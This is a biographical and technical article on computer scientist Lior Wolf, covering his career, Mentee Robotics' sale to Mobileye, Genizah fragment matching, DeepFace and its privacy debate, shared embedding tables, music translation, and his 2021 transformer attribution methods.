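# Lior Wolf: his career and research, from computer vision to explaining transformers

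## Training, university and industry posts, honours and present role

Lior Wolf is a computer scientist who works on computer vision and machine learning. He is a professor at Tel Aviv University and an executive at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of chips and software for driver assistance. Mobileye bought his robot company, Mentee Robotics, in February 2026. Its page *Prof. Lior Wolf* gives his title as Executive Vice President, Humanoids, which means he leads the firm's work on robots with a roughly human shape. Researchers know him for DeepFace, a face recognition system from Facebook that he and three co-authors published in 2014, and for two methods he published with his student Hila Chefer in 2021. These methods show which parts of an input drive the output of a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots and many image models.

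### University and industry posts

Wolf took his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem under Amnon Shashua, a computer vision researcher who founded Mobileye in 1999. The two began publishing together in 2000, and Wolf's university homepage, *Prof. Lior Wolf*, lists eight conference papers from 2000 and 2001, all co-authored with Shashua. All eight concern geometry, specifically how to recover the shape of a scene, or the movement in it, from several pictures. The Org, an online directory of company staff, dates his PhD to between 1996 and 2003 in its entry *Lior Wolf*, but that span probably includes his first degree, since he held a scholarship from an undergraduate honours programme from 1996 to 1999.

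Wolf was a postdoctoral researcher in Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT from 2003 to 2006, according to the directory's dates. Poggio studies how brains and machines learn to see. In his papers from those years, Wolf moved from geometry to programs that learn from examples. Some of these programs imitate the layers of the brain's visual cortex.

Wolf has been on the computer science faculty at Tel Aviv University since 2006. His first course, that autumn, was a seminar on recognising objects in images. For about ten years he taught a range of subjects, including introductory machine learning, machine vision, a programming course called Software 1, and a course on teaching computer science in the community. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, first appears among his courses in spring 2015. From autumn 2017 to autumn 2024, the last semester on his course list, he taught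 only deep learning, one course a year.

The drop in Wolf's teaching helps to date when he joined Facebook. The Org, a staff directory, lists him there from 2017 to May 2021 as a research scientist, research manager and director. The Swiss Economic Forum's speaker profile, *Prof. Lior Wolf*, gives the same three titles at Facebook AI Research, the company's basic research laboratory, but no years. A staff directory is weak evidence for a date, but the other evidence is consistent with a 2017 start. According to Meta's *Yaniv Taigman*, DeepFace's first author set up a small team of the laboratory in Tel Aviv in 2016. Wolf had been writing papers with Taigman since 2008, and the year after the team opened, his courses shrank to one. An undated Facebook announcement from about 2018 named Wolf among the researchers who split their time between the laboratory and a university.

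Facebook compared that arrangement to professors of medicine or law who also practise. It let researchers keep teaching, supervising graduate students and publishing. In 2021 alone, Wolf published speech papers with Taigman and other Facebook colleagues, and the explanation papers with Chefer and another Tel Aviv student, Shir Gur.

Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Lior Wolf*, on the site of its data science centre, still listed him as a research scientist at Facebook AI Research in July 2026. So does *Prof. Wolf Lior*, from Ramot, the company that licenses the university's inventions. Both pages are out of date. Mobileye places the Facebook job before Mentee, and The Org has Wolf starting as Mentee's chief executive in December 2021, seven months after he left Facebook.

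He never gave up the professorship. The Swiss Economic Forum describes it as a part-time full professorship, meaning that he holds the highest academic rank but works reduced hours. His research group remains productive. Wolf lists three papers at NeurIPS 2026, one of the main machine learning conferences, and six for a 2027 conference on language processing. Nearly all nine are about language models.

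### Honours and grants

Wolf's first prize was the best paper award at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2000, which he and Shashua won for work on the geometry of flat surfaces. If a wall is photographed from two different places, a homography, which is a three-by-three table of numbers, maps the position of any point on the wall in one picture to its position in the other. This mapping fails if the points move between the shots, as cars do on a road filmed from above.

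Shashua and Wolf found a rule for three pictures that survives the movement, provided that each moving point travels in a straight line. Suppose one carries a point's three positions over into a single common picture. If the point went straight, the three positions lie on one line. That condition can be written as a single equation,

Σ H<sub>ijk</sub> p<sub>i</sub> p′<sub>j</sub> p″<sub>k</sub> = 0,

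where p, p′ and p″ are the point's positions in the three pictures, each as three coordinates, and H is a block of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 numbers, the "homography tensor" of the paper's title. A point that stands still satisfies the equation too. Each matched point therefore supplies one equation, and with enough matches one can solve for H without knowing beforehand which points moved, as long as enough of them did.

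A year later the pair received an honorable mention for the Marr Prize, the best paper award of the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), for a paper that took their work on moving scenes further. Shashua and Wolf treated a flat picture of a moving three-dimensional scene as a picture of a motionless scene in a space of up to six dimensions, where the extra coordinates describe the motion. A point moving at constant velocity, for instance, needs three numbers for its starting position and three for its velocity. Those six numbers stay the same as the point moves, so it is motionless in the six-dimensional space, and much of the existing mathematics for still scenes applies.

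Wolf's later prizes were in quite different fields. In 2019 he and Oron Ashual received an honorable mention at ICCV for a system that uses a neural network to generate a picture from a user's list of objects, how they relate to one another and what each should look like. In 2024 *Backward Lens*, which Wolf wrote with Shahar Katz, Yonatan Belinkov and Mor Geva, won a best paper award at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. The paper presents a method for reading a language model's training signals as words.

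He has also held a grant from the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research, according to the Michael J. Fox Foundation's biography *Lior Wolf, PhD*. The council funds individual researchers and lets them choose their subject. The grant matters more here than most of his prizes because it funded the two explanation papers of 2021.

### Mentee Robotics

Wolf founded Mentee with two other professors: Shashua, his former supervisor, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a machine learning theorist and Mobileye's chief technology officer. Sources differ slightly on the founding date. The Org lists Wolf as chief executive in December 2021, while SiliconANGLE's *Mobileye to acquire AI humanoid robotics startup Mentee Robotics in $900M deal* (2026) gives 2022. The company set out to design an entire humanoid robot, from the motors to the software, and showed a robot to the public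 in 2024.

Wolf had done little research on robots until then. Only a few of his several hundred papers are about them, including one from 2016 on programming a rigid robot arm by leading it through a movement, and one from 2022 on inverse kinematics, the problem of finding the joint angles that bring a limb to a chosen position. Mentee's work is done inside the company, so outsiders know it mainly from demonstrations and press releases, whereas the papers on attribution give enough detail for other groups to repeat the experiments.

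On 6 January 2026 Mobileye (2026) announced that it would buy Mentee, whose robot was then in its third generation. The price was about $900 million: $612 million in cash, SiliconANGLE reported, and up to 26.2 million Mobileye shares. The deal closed in early February.

The purchase was large for Mobileye. The cash part alone took about a third of the $1.8 billion in cash that the company held at the end of 2025 (Mobileye, 2026). The whole price is nearly half of the revenue Mobileye expects for 2026, which Gasgoo's *Mobileye Q3 FY2026 Revenue Edges Down 2% YoY to $492 Million* (2026) puts at between $1.995 billion and $2.02 billion.

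Mentee had raised only $17 million, in a single round led by the investment firm Ahren Innovation Capital, according to CTech, the English edition of the Israeli business daily Calcalist. The price was more than fifty times that sum, for a company that did not plan to sell robots in quantity for another two years. Mobileye was buying a team and a way of training robots. The Robot Report, a trade publication, singles out Mentee's "Real2Sim2Real" pipeline, in which engineers record a real setting, build a simulation from the recording, let the robot practise there and then transfer the learned behaviour to the physical machine. Practice in simulation is cheap, and falls do not damage the robot.

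Shashua had a conflict of interest in the sale because he was chief executive of the buyer and a founder of the seller, in which he and the other founders held shares. According to The Robot Report, he abstained from voting on matters related to the transaction, and the proposal came from a strategic committee that included independent directors and Intel, Mobileye's largest shareholder. These were real safeguards, especially Intel's involvement, since Intel holds a majority of Mobileye and had its own money at stake, but they do not show whether the price was right. Mobileye told CTech that it first decided to buy a robotics company, then compared several candidates and chose Mentee for its superior technology. This is not an independent account, since Shashua was running Mobileye at the time.

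Wolf's public remarks on the sale are also company statements. In the announcement, which Pulse 2.0's *Mobileye To Buy Mentee Robotics For $900 Million To Expand Physical AI* reproduces, he said he was proud of what the team had done "in just four years". He said the aim had been to combine AI with closely integrated hardware and so "make humanoid robots truly useful in real-world environments". He also said that joining Mobileye would give Mentee computing infrastructure and experience in bringing products to market, and would speed up the arrival of "scalable, safe, and cost-effective humanoid solutions". The remarks are typical of an acquisition announcement, describing what Wolf wants the robots to do without giving measurements of what they could already do.

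Mentee planned its first trials at customers' sites for 2026, with the robots working autonomously, without remote control, and series production for 2028. Robotics Press' *Mentee Robotics*, a company profile and not a strong source, gives both dates. It also reports that as of March 2026 nobody had disclosed a named commercial deployment, and that the evidence for the robot came from laboratories and demonstrations, such as one in which it moved boxes.

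It is unclear whether the trials have begun. In its most recent public statement on Mentee, the quarterly results of 29 October 2026 (Chinese text in e-works' *Mobileye 发布 2026 财年第三季度财报*), Mobileye reported that Nvidia had recognised Mentee's robot as a leading example of AI in a physical body, and that Mentee uses Nvidia's Isaac software for simulation. It did not mention any customer trial. This is some evidence that none had begun, because a company would have good reason to tell its investors about a trial at a customer's site, though a customer may have asked for secrecy. Nvidia's praise is weak evidence either way, because Nvidia supplies the tools that Mentee uses.

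CTech reported at the time of the sale that Mentee would continue as an independent unit within Mobileye. On its page about Wolf, as of August 2026, Mobileye describes him as Mentee's former chief executive and says he is in charge of all Mobileye's humanoid work. He seems to have kept the same job in practice under a new title, though no later source confirms this.

Wolf's superior, Shashua, announced in July 2026 that he would step down as Mobileye's chief executive once the board had found a successor. Awan (2026), in the magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, reported that Shashua would stay on as a director and that the board had offered him the chairmanship. Mobileye still had no successor on 29 October, according to Globes' *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3* (2026). The new chief executive will take over a robot business that Shashua helped to found and then presented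 to investors as the beginning of "Mobileye 3.0". Series production of the robots is still more than a year away.

### Transformers, attention maps and attribution

Wolf's research on explanations uses a few terms that a photograph of a cat sitting next to a dog can illustrate. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which it tunes on examples until it can, say, name the animals in new pictures. A transformer is a neural network that processes its input as a set of tokens and lets each token draw information from the others, which is called attention. In a text, a token is a word or part of one. In the photograph, it is a small square, and a typical image transformer cuts the picture into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 squares. A square on the cat's ear might draw heavily on the squares of the cat's face and hardly at all on the sofa. An attention map is the table of these weights,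 with a row and a column for every token, and the transformer computes several in each layer. At the end it produces one score for "cat" and another for "dog". An attribution gives every square a number for how much it contributed to one of those scores. One would expect high numbers on the cat for "cat" and on the dog for "dog". But the attribution has to reflect what the network used, so if the network recognised the cat by the food bowl in front of it, the high numbers belong on the bowl. Attention maps alone cannot provide these attributions, because the transformer computes the same maps whether one asks about the cat or the dog.

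## Research on vision, faces, manuscripts and language models

After doctoral work on the geometry of several camera views, which dealt with where things are in a scene, Wolf turned to object recognition at MIT. In *Robust Object Recognition with Cortex-like Mechanisms* (2007), Thomas Serre, Wolf, Poggio and two others built a recognition program based on a model of the visual cortex. One layer compares small regions of an image with stored patterns, and the next keeps only the strongest match among neighbouring positions, so small shifts of the object have little effect.

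### Matching fragments from the Cairo Genizah

For centuries the Jews of old Cairo stored worn-out writings in the attic of a synagogue instead of destroying them. Scholars and collectors emptied the attic from the 1890s on and carried about 350,000 fragments, mostly from the 10th to the 15th century, to some 75 libraries and private collections. Pages of one book may now be in New York, Geneva and Cambridge. Scholars call a set of fragments from the same manuscript a join. They used to find joins by visiting libraries, reading catalogues and remembering what they had seen elsewhere.

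*Automatically Identifying Join Candidates in the Cairo Genizah* (Wolf, Littman and colleagues, 2009) presented software that proposes joins for an expert to check. The group included Nachum Dershowitz, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, and staff of the Friedberg Genizah Project, a charity that was photographing the whole collection.

The software compares the handwriting because it cannot read the texts. It cuts the fragment out of the photograph, turns the lines of writing horizontal and reduces the picture to ink and background. Hebrew letters rarely touch, so a connected patch of ink is usually one letter. The program describes the strokes around each patch as a list of numbers, then matches each description to the nearest entry in a dictionary of typical shapes. In *Automatic Palaeographic Exploration of Genizah Manuscripts*, Wolf, Dershowitz and colleagues (2010) built this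 dictionary from 100,000 descriptions taken from 500 documents. The program counts how often each shape occurs on a page and uses the counts as a signature of the handwriting. The researchers also tried recording how close a page comes to each typical shape, a technique from Wolf's years at MIT.

Two signatures can be similar merely because both scribes wrote in a common regional style. Wolf had met a similar difficulty with faces, and he reused a score that he had developed with Tal Hassner and Yaniv Taigman for deciding whether two photographs show the same person. For two pages p and q, this "one-shot similarity" is

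S(p, q) = f<sub>p</sub>(q) + f<sub>q</sub>(p).

The program gets f<sub>p</sub> by learning a boundary between page p and a background set of pages from other manuscripts. The value f<sub>p</sub>(q) measures how far q falls on p's side of that boundary. The program then repeats the calculation with the two pages swapped and adds the two values. The total is high when the features that distinguish p from the background also distinguish q.

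The final score combined handwriting, eight measurements of the page (such as the number of lines and the space between them), and the subject given in library catalogues. Wolf and his co-authors tested it on pairs of pages whose status scholars already knew. They set the threshold so that the program wrongly accepted one in 1,000 pairs that did not belong together. At that setting, the program found 36% of the true joins using the page measurements alone and 76% using handwriting alone. The full system, with separate dictionaries for six styles of script, found 84.5%.

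One false match in 1,000 sounds strict, but the 31,315 pages in the test collection form about 490 million pairs, and a thousandth of that is 490,000 false matches. The share of new proposals that experts confirmed is therefore a better guide to the software's value, and Wolf and colleagues reported it for three searches:

| Search | Proposals checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| First, small collection | top 30 | 80% |
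| Pairs involving the Geneva collection | top 100 | about 30% |
| Pairs held by different libraries | top 2,000 | 24% |

The 24% includes "weak" joins, where the same scribe seems to have written two different manuscripts, and falls to 17% without them. Many of the failures came from blank pages, which the program rated as very similar to one another. The figure rose to 44.8% after the researchers removed 49 empty fragments.

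Even a 24% success rate saves a great deal of work. The expert spent about two and a half hours on the first 30 pairs, or five minutes each, so finding a new join takes roughly 20 minutes of an expert's time. One of the new joins was between a page in Geneva and a page in New York, both from a lost legal work by Saadia Gaon, a 10th-century rabbi and philosopher.

By 2011 scholars had verified about 1,000 new joins, a remarkable number for a few months' work. In *Active Clustering of Document Fragments*, Wolf, Litwak and colleagues put the total from a century of scholarship at a few thousand. A Tel Aviv University press release, *Piecing together the priceless 'Cairo Genizah'* (2011), overstated the result by calling it almost equal to that total.

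The same paper went from matching pairs of pages to grouping pages into whole manuscripts. If page A belongs with B and B with C, then A must belong with C, and a program can use this rule to catch mistakes in the pairwise scores. The new program also used catalogue entries, which often contradict one another, and referred cases it could not settle to an expert.

The software then became a public tool. *Where is my Other Half?*, a 2014 conference paper by Ben-Shalom, Choueka, Wolf and colleagues, describes comparing 158,000 legible fragments with one another. Comparing all 12.4 billion pairs took 20 processors 37 days. Visitors to the project's website could enter a fragment's number to see the 100 most similar ones, then move the images around on the screen to check whether the edges fitted. The researchers wrote that if a fragment has a partner, the partner is almost always among the 100,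 but they gave no measurement to support this.

Tel Aviv researchers are still working on finding joins automatically, now without Wolf. In *Bag of Bags*, Gogawale, Grudka and colleagues (2026) credit the 2011 journal version of his work, *Identifying join candidates in the Cairo Genizah* by Wolf, Littman and colleagues, as the first attempt to do this. They say its weakness is the amount of computation needed to compare every pair. Their method builds a separate dictionary of shapes for each page, because a shared dictionary blurs the small differences between scribes. It ranked a true partner first for 78.4% of the fragments, compared with 73.9% for the best method with a shared dictionary. The test had only 287 images and did not include the 2011 system, so it is better evidence for separate dictionaries than for progress since 2011.

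Reading the texts may bring a larger change. Dershowitz is one of four leaders of MiDRASH, a project that has a €10 million European grant and is training programs to transcribe the whole Genizah. Fewer than 10% of the fragments had transcriptions when the project presented its first findings, according to Ynetnews' *National Library initiative aims to make all Cairo Genizah texts searchable worldwide*. Once the fragments are transcribed, a program could also look for a sentence that breaks off on one and continues on another.

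### DeepFace

Taigman, who helped to develop the one-shot score, earned his master's degree at Tel Aviv University and co-founded Face.com, a face recognition company. According to Meta, he joined Facebook when it bought Face.com in 2012. His best-known paper with Wolf is DeepFace, by Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014). It lists Tel Aviv University as Wolf's only affiliation, while the three other authors were at Facebook. Wolf joined Facebook about three years later.

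DeepFace determines whether two photographs show the same person. This is difficult mainly because one face seen from two angles can look less alike than two different faces seen from the front. The program therefore first turns every face towards the camera. It finds six points on the eyes, nose and mouth and uses them to centre, scale and straighten the face. This does not help when the head is turned to one side, so the program locates 67 more points and matches them to the same points on an average three-dimensional head. It works out the angle of the camera from this match. Finally, it divides the face into triangles between the points and stretches each triangle to the place it would occupy in a frontal view.

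After this alignment, an eye always appears in about the same part of the picture, and DeepFace's design makes use of that. Most image networks of the time applied the same small pattern detectors everywhere in a picture. Three of DeepFace's layers learn different detectors for each position, so the area between eye and eyebrow gets its own. With this design, the network has more than 120 million adjustable numbers in all, and training a network of that size requires a great many examples.

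Facebook had a training set of 4.4 million photographs of 4,030 people, with 800 to 1,200 of each person. The researchers trained a network to tell which of these people a photograph showed. They then discarded its last layer, which identifies the person, and used the output of the layer below as a description of the face. Two photographs probably show the same person if their descriptions are similar, even if that person was not in the training set.

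The standard test was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 web photographs of celebrities. DeepFace correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person in 97.35% of 6,000 pairs, compared with 96.33% for the best earlier program. People who saw cropped versions of the same photographs were correct 97.53% of the time.

Alignment accounted for much of the accuracy. A single DeepFace network scored 97.0% with full alignment, 94.3% without the three-dimensional step and 87.9% with no alignment. Reducing the training data also lowered accuracy. When Taigman and colleagues trained the network on a tenth of the images, its error rate on Facebook's own test photographs rose from 8.7% to 20.7%.

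The comparison with people holds only for this test. Professional photographers took most of its pictures, and about three-quarters of the people in them are men. On YouTube clips, which are blurrier, DeepFace scored 91.4%, compared with 79.7% for the best earlier method. Searching a large database is also harder than judging one pair because, as with the Genizah, a small error rate produces many false matches when a program makes millions of comparisons.

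Other systems soon overtook DeepFace. In 2015 Google's FaceNet reached 99.63% on the same benchmark without three-dimensional alignment, after training on about 200 million photographs. With enough data, a network could learn to handle turned heads by itself. DeepFace's lasting contribution was its approach of training a large network on millions of named faces, then using the network's internal description of a face to compare people it had not been trained on.

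### The privacy objection

Critics of face recognition fear that it will end anonymity in public. A camera can record people's faces without their noticing, and they cannot change their faces as they could a stolen password. DeepFace also raises a question of consent, because people had put their pictures on Facebook to share them with friends. Taigman and colleagues do not discuss whether the 4,030 people had agreed to the use of their pictures. They call the social implications of face recognition "far reaching" and remark that the gap between machines and people "serves as a buffer from having to deal with these implications". Their result nearly closed that gap on the main benchmark, but they do not return to the subject.

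Facebook used face recognition to suggest names for the people in users' photographs. Users sued in Illinois, where a company needs consent to collect face data, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million. In November 2021 its parent company, newly renamed Meta, announced that it would shut the system down and delete the stored face data of more than a billion people. The New York Times reported that Meta would keep the DeepFace software and had not ruled out face recognition in future products.

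Meta returned to face recognition in October 2024, when it began testing the technology to detect advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces and to let people locked out of their accounts prove who they are with a video selfie. It extended both uses to Britain and the European Union in 2025. Meta says it deletes the face data after each comparison, but users have to trust that it does. These uses are much narrower than naming everyone in a photograph, so the objection to the old system applies less strongly to them.

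Wolf has also worked on protection against face recognition. In *Live Face De-Identification in Video* (2019), Oran Gafni, Wolf and Taigman presented a network that alters a face in a video while keeping it natural-looking and preserving its pose, expression and lighting. The network receives a description of the person's identity from a face recognition program and learns to produce a face whose description is as different as possible. It works on people who were not in its training data and runs fast enough for live video. It can protect people in videos that they or a cooperative publisher process first, but it does nothing against a stranger's camera. A face altered to mislead today's recognition programs also may not mislead later ones.

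### One table for input and output words

*Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2017), which Wolf wrote with his student Ofir Press, changes one detail of a language model. Such a model predicts the next word of a text and usually contains two large tables, each with one row of numbers per word. The first turns every word the model reads into a row of numbers. From these rows the network computes a summary h of the text so far. The second table turns the summary into a prediction: the score of a word is the product of h with that word's row,

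score(w) = h · v<sub>w</sub>,

and the word with the highest score is the most likely to come next. Press and Wolf proposed using one table for both jobs.

With 50,000 words and 1,000 numbers per word, each table holds 50 million numbers. Using one shared table instead of two means the model has 50 million fewer numbers to store and learn.

Press and Wolf found that sharing the table made a large model both smaller and better at predicting words. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, sharing cut the model from 66 million to 51 million numbers and lowered its perplexity from 78.4 to 74.3. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The smaller model fitted its training text less closely but did better on new text, which suggests that the second table had partly served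 to memorise the training text.

Press and Wolf also studied how training changes the tables. In the input table, a word's row changes only when the word appears in the text, so the rows of rare words hardly improve. In the output table, every row changes at every step, because training raises the score of the correct word and lowers the scores of all the others. A shared table receives both kinds of update, and they showed that it ends up more like a separate output table than a separate input table. Translation models may have a third table for the source language, and sharing all three reduced the model to less than half its size without making the translations worse.

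Hakan Inan, Khashayar Khosravi and Richard Socher arrived at the same idea independently at about the same time. It spread quickly. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, cites Press and Wolf, and its model uses the same embedding table for input and output. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, also shares the table.

Some current models still share the table, and the choice often depends on size. In Qwen3, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2025, the versions with up to 4 billion adjustable numbers share it, while the larger versions of the same design, from 8 billion up, keep two. Sharing saves a larger fraction of a small model. Qwen3 has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, and in the smallest model one table takes up about 156 million of the 600 million numbers, or about a quarter. In the 32-billion model a table takes up only about 2%,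 so a second one adds little to its size and allows reading and predicting to be treated differently. Google's Gemma 3 models, however, share the table even at 27 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish this detail for their leading models.

### Translating music

At Facebook, Wolf worked with Taigman and Adam Polyak on programs that generate speech, pictures and music. Much of this work aimed to change the style of something while keeping its content. *A Universal Music Translation Network*, which Noam Mor, Wolf, Polyak and Taigman presented in 2019, describes a network that converts a recording of one instrument into the same piece played on another.

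Hardly any pairs of recordings exist that match the same performance note for note on two instruments, such as piano and harpsichord, so Mor and his colleagues trained the program on unpaired recordings. These came from six kinds of classical music, including Mozart symphonies, Beethoven piano sonatas and Bach organ works. One shared network, the encoder, turns any recording into a compact code, and six decoders, one for each kind of music, turn the code back into sound. In training, each decoder only reconstructs recordings of its own kind.

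This alone would not produce a translator, because the encoder could write "this is a piano" into the code and the decoders would come to depend on it. A further network therefore tries to guess from the code which kind of music it came from, and the encoder learns to make it fail. For a recording s of kind j, the encoder E and decoder D<sub>j</sub> minimise

error(D<sub>j</sub>(E(s′)), s) − λ · error(C(E(s′)), j),

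where C is the guessing network, λ sets how much its failure counts, and s′ is the recording with its pitch slightly distorted in places. The distortion keeps the encoder from simply copying the sound. What remains in the code is mostly melody and timing. To translate a piano piece for the organ, one encodes it and passes the code to the organ decoder.

The encoder could handle sounds that were not in its training set, so a person could whistle a tune and hear an orchestra play it. The team also asked professional musicians to play piano versions of the same pieces. Listeners rated the musicians' versions higher, both for sound and for how well they matched the original, but the network required no score and no skill from the user.

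Wolf and Eliya Nachmani applied the method to singing in the same year, replacing the separate decoders with one decoder and a short list of numbers for each singer. Researchers have since taken a different approach to music generation. Meta's MusicGen (2023), which Wolf did not work on, is a transformer that composes from a written description and can follow a given melody, so it doesn't need a separate decoder for each style. Wolf and Taigman moved on to video. Their most recent joint paper, *VideoJAM* (2025), whose first author is Hila Chefer, trains video generators to predict movement along with appearance, because models that learn from appearance alone often produce bodies that move in impossible ways.

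## The 2021 methods for explaining transformers, with Hila Chefer

Hila Chefer was a master's student at Tel Aviv University when she, Shir Gur and Wolf developed their two methods for explaining transformers, and both papers came out of her thesis research. Gur had already worked with Wolf on explanations for convolutional networks, an older type of image network that doesn't use attention. The three presented one paper at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in June 2021 and the other at ICCV that October.

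### Attention maps and attention rollout

The easiest way to explain a transformer is to display its attention maps, but these are the same for every class. An attention weight measures only how much of one token's content goes into another token. That content may raise the score for a class such as "cat", lower it or leave it unchanged, and later layers can transform it further. Each layer also has several attention heads, each with its own map, and some heads matter much more than others.

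Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), combines the maps of all the layers. For each layer, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) sets out, it computes

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I,

where A is the attention map and I is the identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The identity represents the skip connection, a shortcut that adds each token's old content to the result of the attention step. Rollout then multiplies the tables of all the layers, which accounts for indirect routes. If token c draws on b with weight 0.4, and b drew on a with weight 0.5 in the layer before, this route adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to a's influence on c.

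Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout matched the effect of blanking out tokens better than raw attention did. But rollout still gives the same picture for every class, and it counts attention to evidence against a class as support for that class.

### Transformer Attribution

In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), Chefer, Gur and Wolf kept rollout's multiplication across layers but replaced the attention weights with scores that depend on the class. They later called this method Transformer Attribution.

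It begins with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that starts from the output and works back towards the input. The chosen class gets a relevance of 1 and every other class gets 0. Each unit of the network then divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

R<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> (x<sub>j</sub>w<sub>ji</sub> / Σ<sub>j′</sub> x<sub>j′</sub>w<sub>j′i</sub>) R<sub>i</sub>

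Here x<sub>j</sub> is the value of input j, w<sub>ji</sub> is the weight that connects it to unit i, and R<sub>i</sub> is the relevance that unit i divides among its inputs.

Standard LRP assumes that the values inside a network are never negative, but in transformers they can be. Chefer and colleagues therefore divide a unit's relevance only among inputs whose contribution, x<sub>j</sub>w<sub>ji</sub>, is zero or more. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a unit with a relevance of 1, they receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A negative input with a negative weight makes a positive contribution, so it also gets a share, whereas the standard rule would give it nothing.

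Skip connections cause trouble because they add two values that may nearly cancel. If the values are 100 and −99, their sum is 1, so dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion gives 100 to one side and −99 to the other. The total is correct, but the shares can grow very large over many layers. Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares according to their absolute size, to 100/199 and 99/199, or about 0.503 and 0.497. They apply the same correction where the network multiplies an attention map by the tokens' content, because plain LRP gives the full relevance to both factors and so doubles the total. The correction preserves the total through these steps, a property known as conservation. Wolf returned to the problem of conserving relevance with other colleagues in 2022.

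LRP produces a relevance score for every entry in every attention map. The method multiplies each score by a gradient, which is the rate at which the class score would change if that attention weight rose slightly. It sets negative products to zero and averages the rest over the heads. Because the negative values go first, a head that opposes the class cannot cancel one that supports it. With M for the resulting table, the last step is

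C = (I + M<sub>1</sub>)(I + M<sub>2</sub>) … (I + M<sub>B</sub>),

where M<sub>1</sub> belongs to the layer nearest the output and M<sub>B</sub> to the layer nearest the input.

The explanation comes from a single row of C, the row for the summary token. The image transformer has this token in addition to the 196 squares of the photograph. The token collects information from the squares, and the network classifies the picture from it alone. Its row has one number for each square. The method arranges these numbers in the 14-by-14 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph.

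### The generic method, without LRP

LRP needs custom code for every type of layer in a network. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, showed that they could do without it. Their generic method uses the attention weights themselves in place of the LRP scores. For each layer it computes

Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)<sup>+</sup>,

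where ∇A holds the gradients, ⊙ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry, and + means setting negative results to zero. It then updates a relevance table R:

R ← R + ĀR

R starts as the identity because each token at first contains only its own content. The updates run from the first layer to the last. Since R + ĀR equals (I + Ā)R, these updates perform the same multiplication across layers as Transformer Attribution.

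An invented example with one layer, one head and three tokens shows the effect of the gradient. The summary token pays attention to itself, token a and token b:

| | Summary token | Token a | Token b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Gradient | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Product | 0.02 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Row of Ā | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Row of R after the layer | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0 |

(The other rows of Ā are zero.) Token b gets no relevance because attending to it lowered the class score, even though the summary token gave b more attention than it gave itself. Rollout would have given 0.25 to a and 0.15 to b.

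Token b could still gain relevance indirectly. If a had drawn on b in an earlier layer, with an entry of 0.3 in that layer's Ā, b would receive 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.06 through a. But the result never shows that b counted against the class. A score of zero can mean that a token was irrelevant or that it was evidence against the class, and a user has to compute another map for a competing class to find out which.

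### Models that combine images and text

Many transformers take both a picture and a text, and the generic method was the first that Chefer and colleagues knew of to cover all the common designs. VisualBERT, which answers questions about pictures, puts words and image regions into one sequence, so the update above works unchanged. LXMERT does the same job but keeps them in separate sequences, with layers in which words and image regions draw on each other.

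For LXMERT the method keeps four relevance tables: words to words, regions to regions, and one for each direction between them. The two mixed tables start at zero, since at first neither side contains anything from the other. When words (t) draw on image regions (i), the update is

R<sup>ti</sup> ← R<sup>ti</sup> + (R̄<sup>tt</sup>)<sup>T</sup> Ā R̄<sup>ii</sup>.

The table to the left of Ā accounts for earlier mixing among the words, and the table to the right accounts for earlier mixing among the image regions. The bar over these two tables means they have been rescaled. Multiplying by gradients makes the entries small, so the method scales up what each token received from others until it sums to 1, the same weight as the token's own content. The image regions may also hold content they received from words earlier, which the method attributes to those words with R<sup>tt</sup> ← R<sup>tt</sup>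 + ĀR<sup>it</sup>.

CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model for scoring how well an image and a text match, needs none of these mixed tables because it processes the image and the text in separate networks and compares only their final summaries. In *No Token Left Behind*, Paiss, Chefer and Wolf (2022) ran the basic update separately for the image and the text, using the gradient of the match score. For the text, they read the row of the token that marks its end, which CLIP uses as the summary. The match score depends on both inputs, so the same word can have high relevance with one image and low relevance with another.

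### Tests on images and text

The main evidence for both methods comes from perturbation tests on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Chefer and colleagues computed a relevance map for each picture, hid more and more of its pixels, and measured how often the transformer still classified the pictures correctly. If the maps are faithful, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-scoring pixels are hidden first, and only slightly when the lowest-scoring ones are. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, in percent, as the hidden share rises from 10% to 90%.

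The last column gives the percentage of pixels that each map correctly assigned to object or background. This segmentation test used 4,276 pictures in which people had outlined the objects. Grad-CAM is an older method for convolutional networks that weights a late layer's features by their gradients.

| Method | Most relevant hidden first (lower is better) | Least relevant hidden first (higher is better) | Pixels correct |
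|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 64.44 |
| LRP, back to the input | 41.94 | 43.49 | 51.09 |
| LRP, last attention layer only | 19.64 | 50.49 | 76.31 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70 |
| Generic method | 17.32 | 54.61 | not reported |

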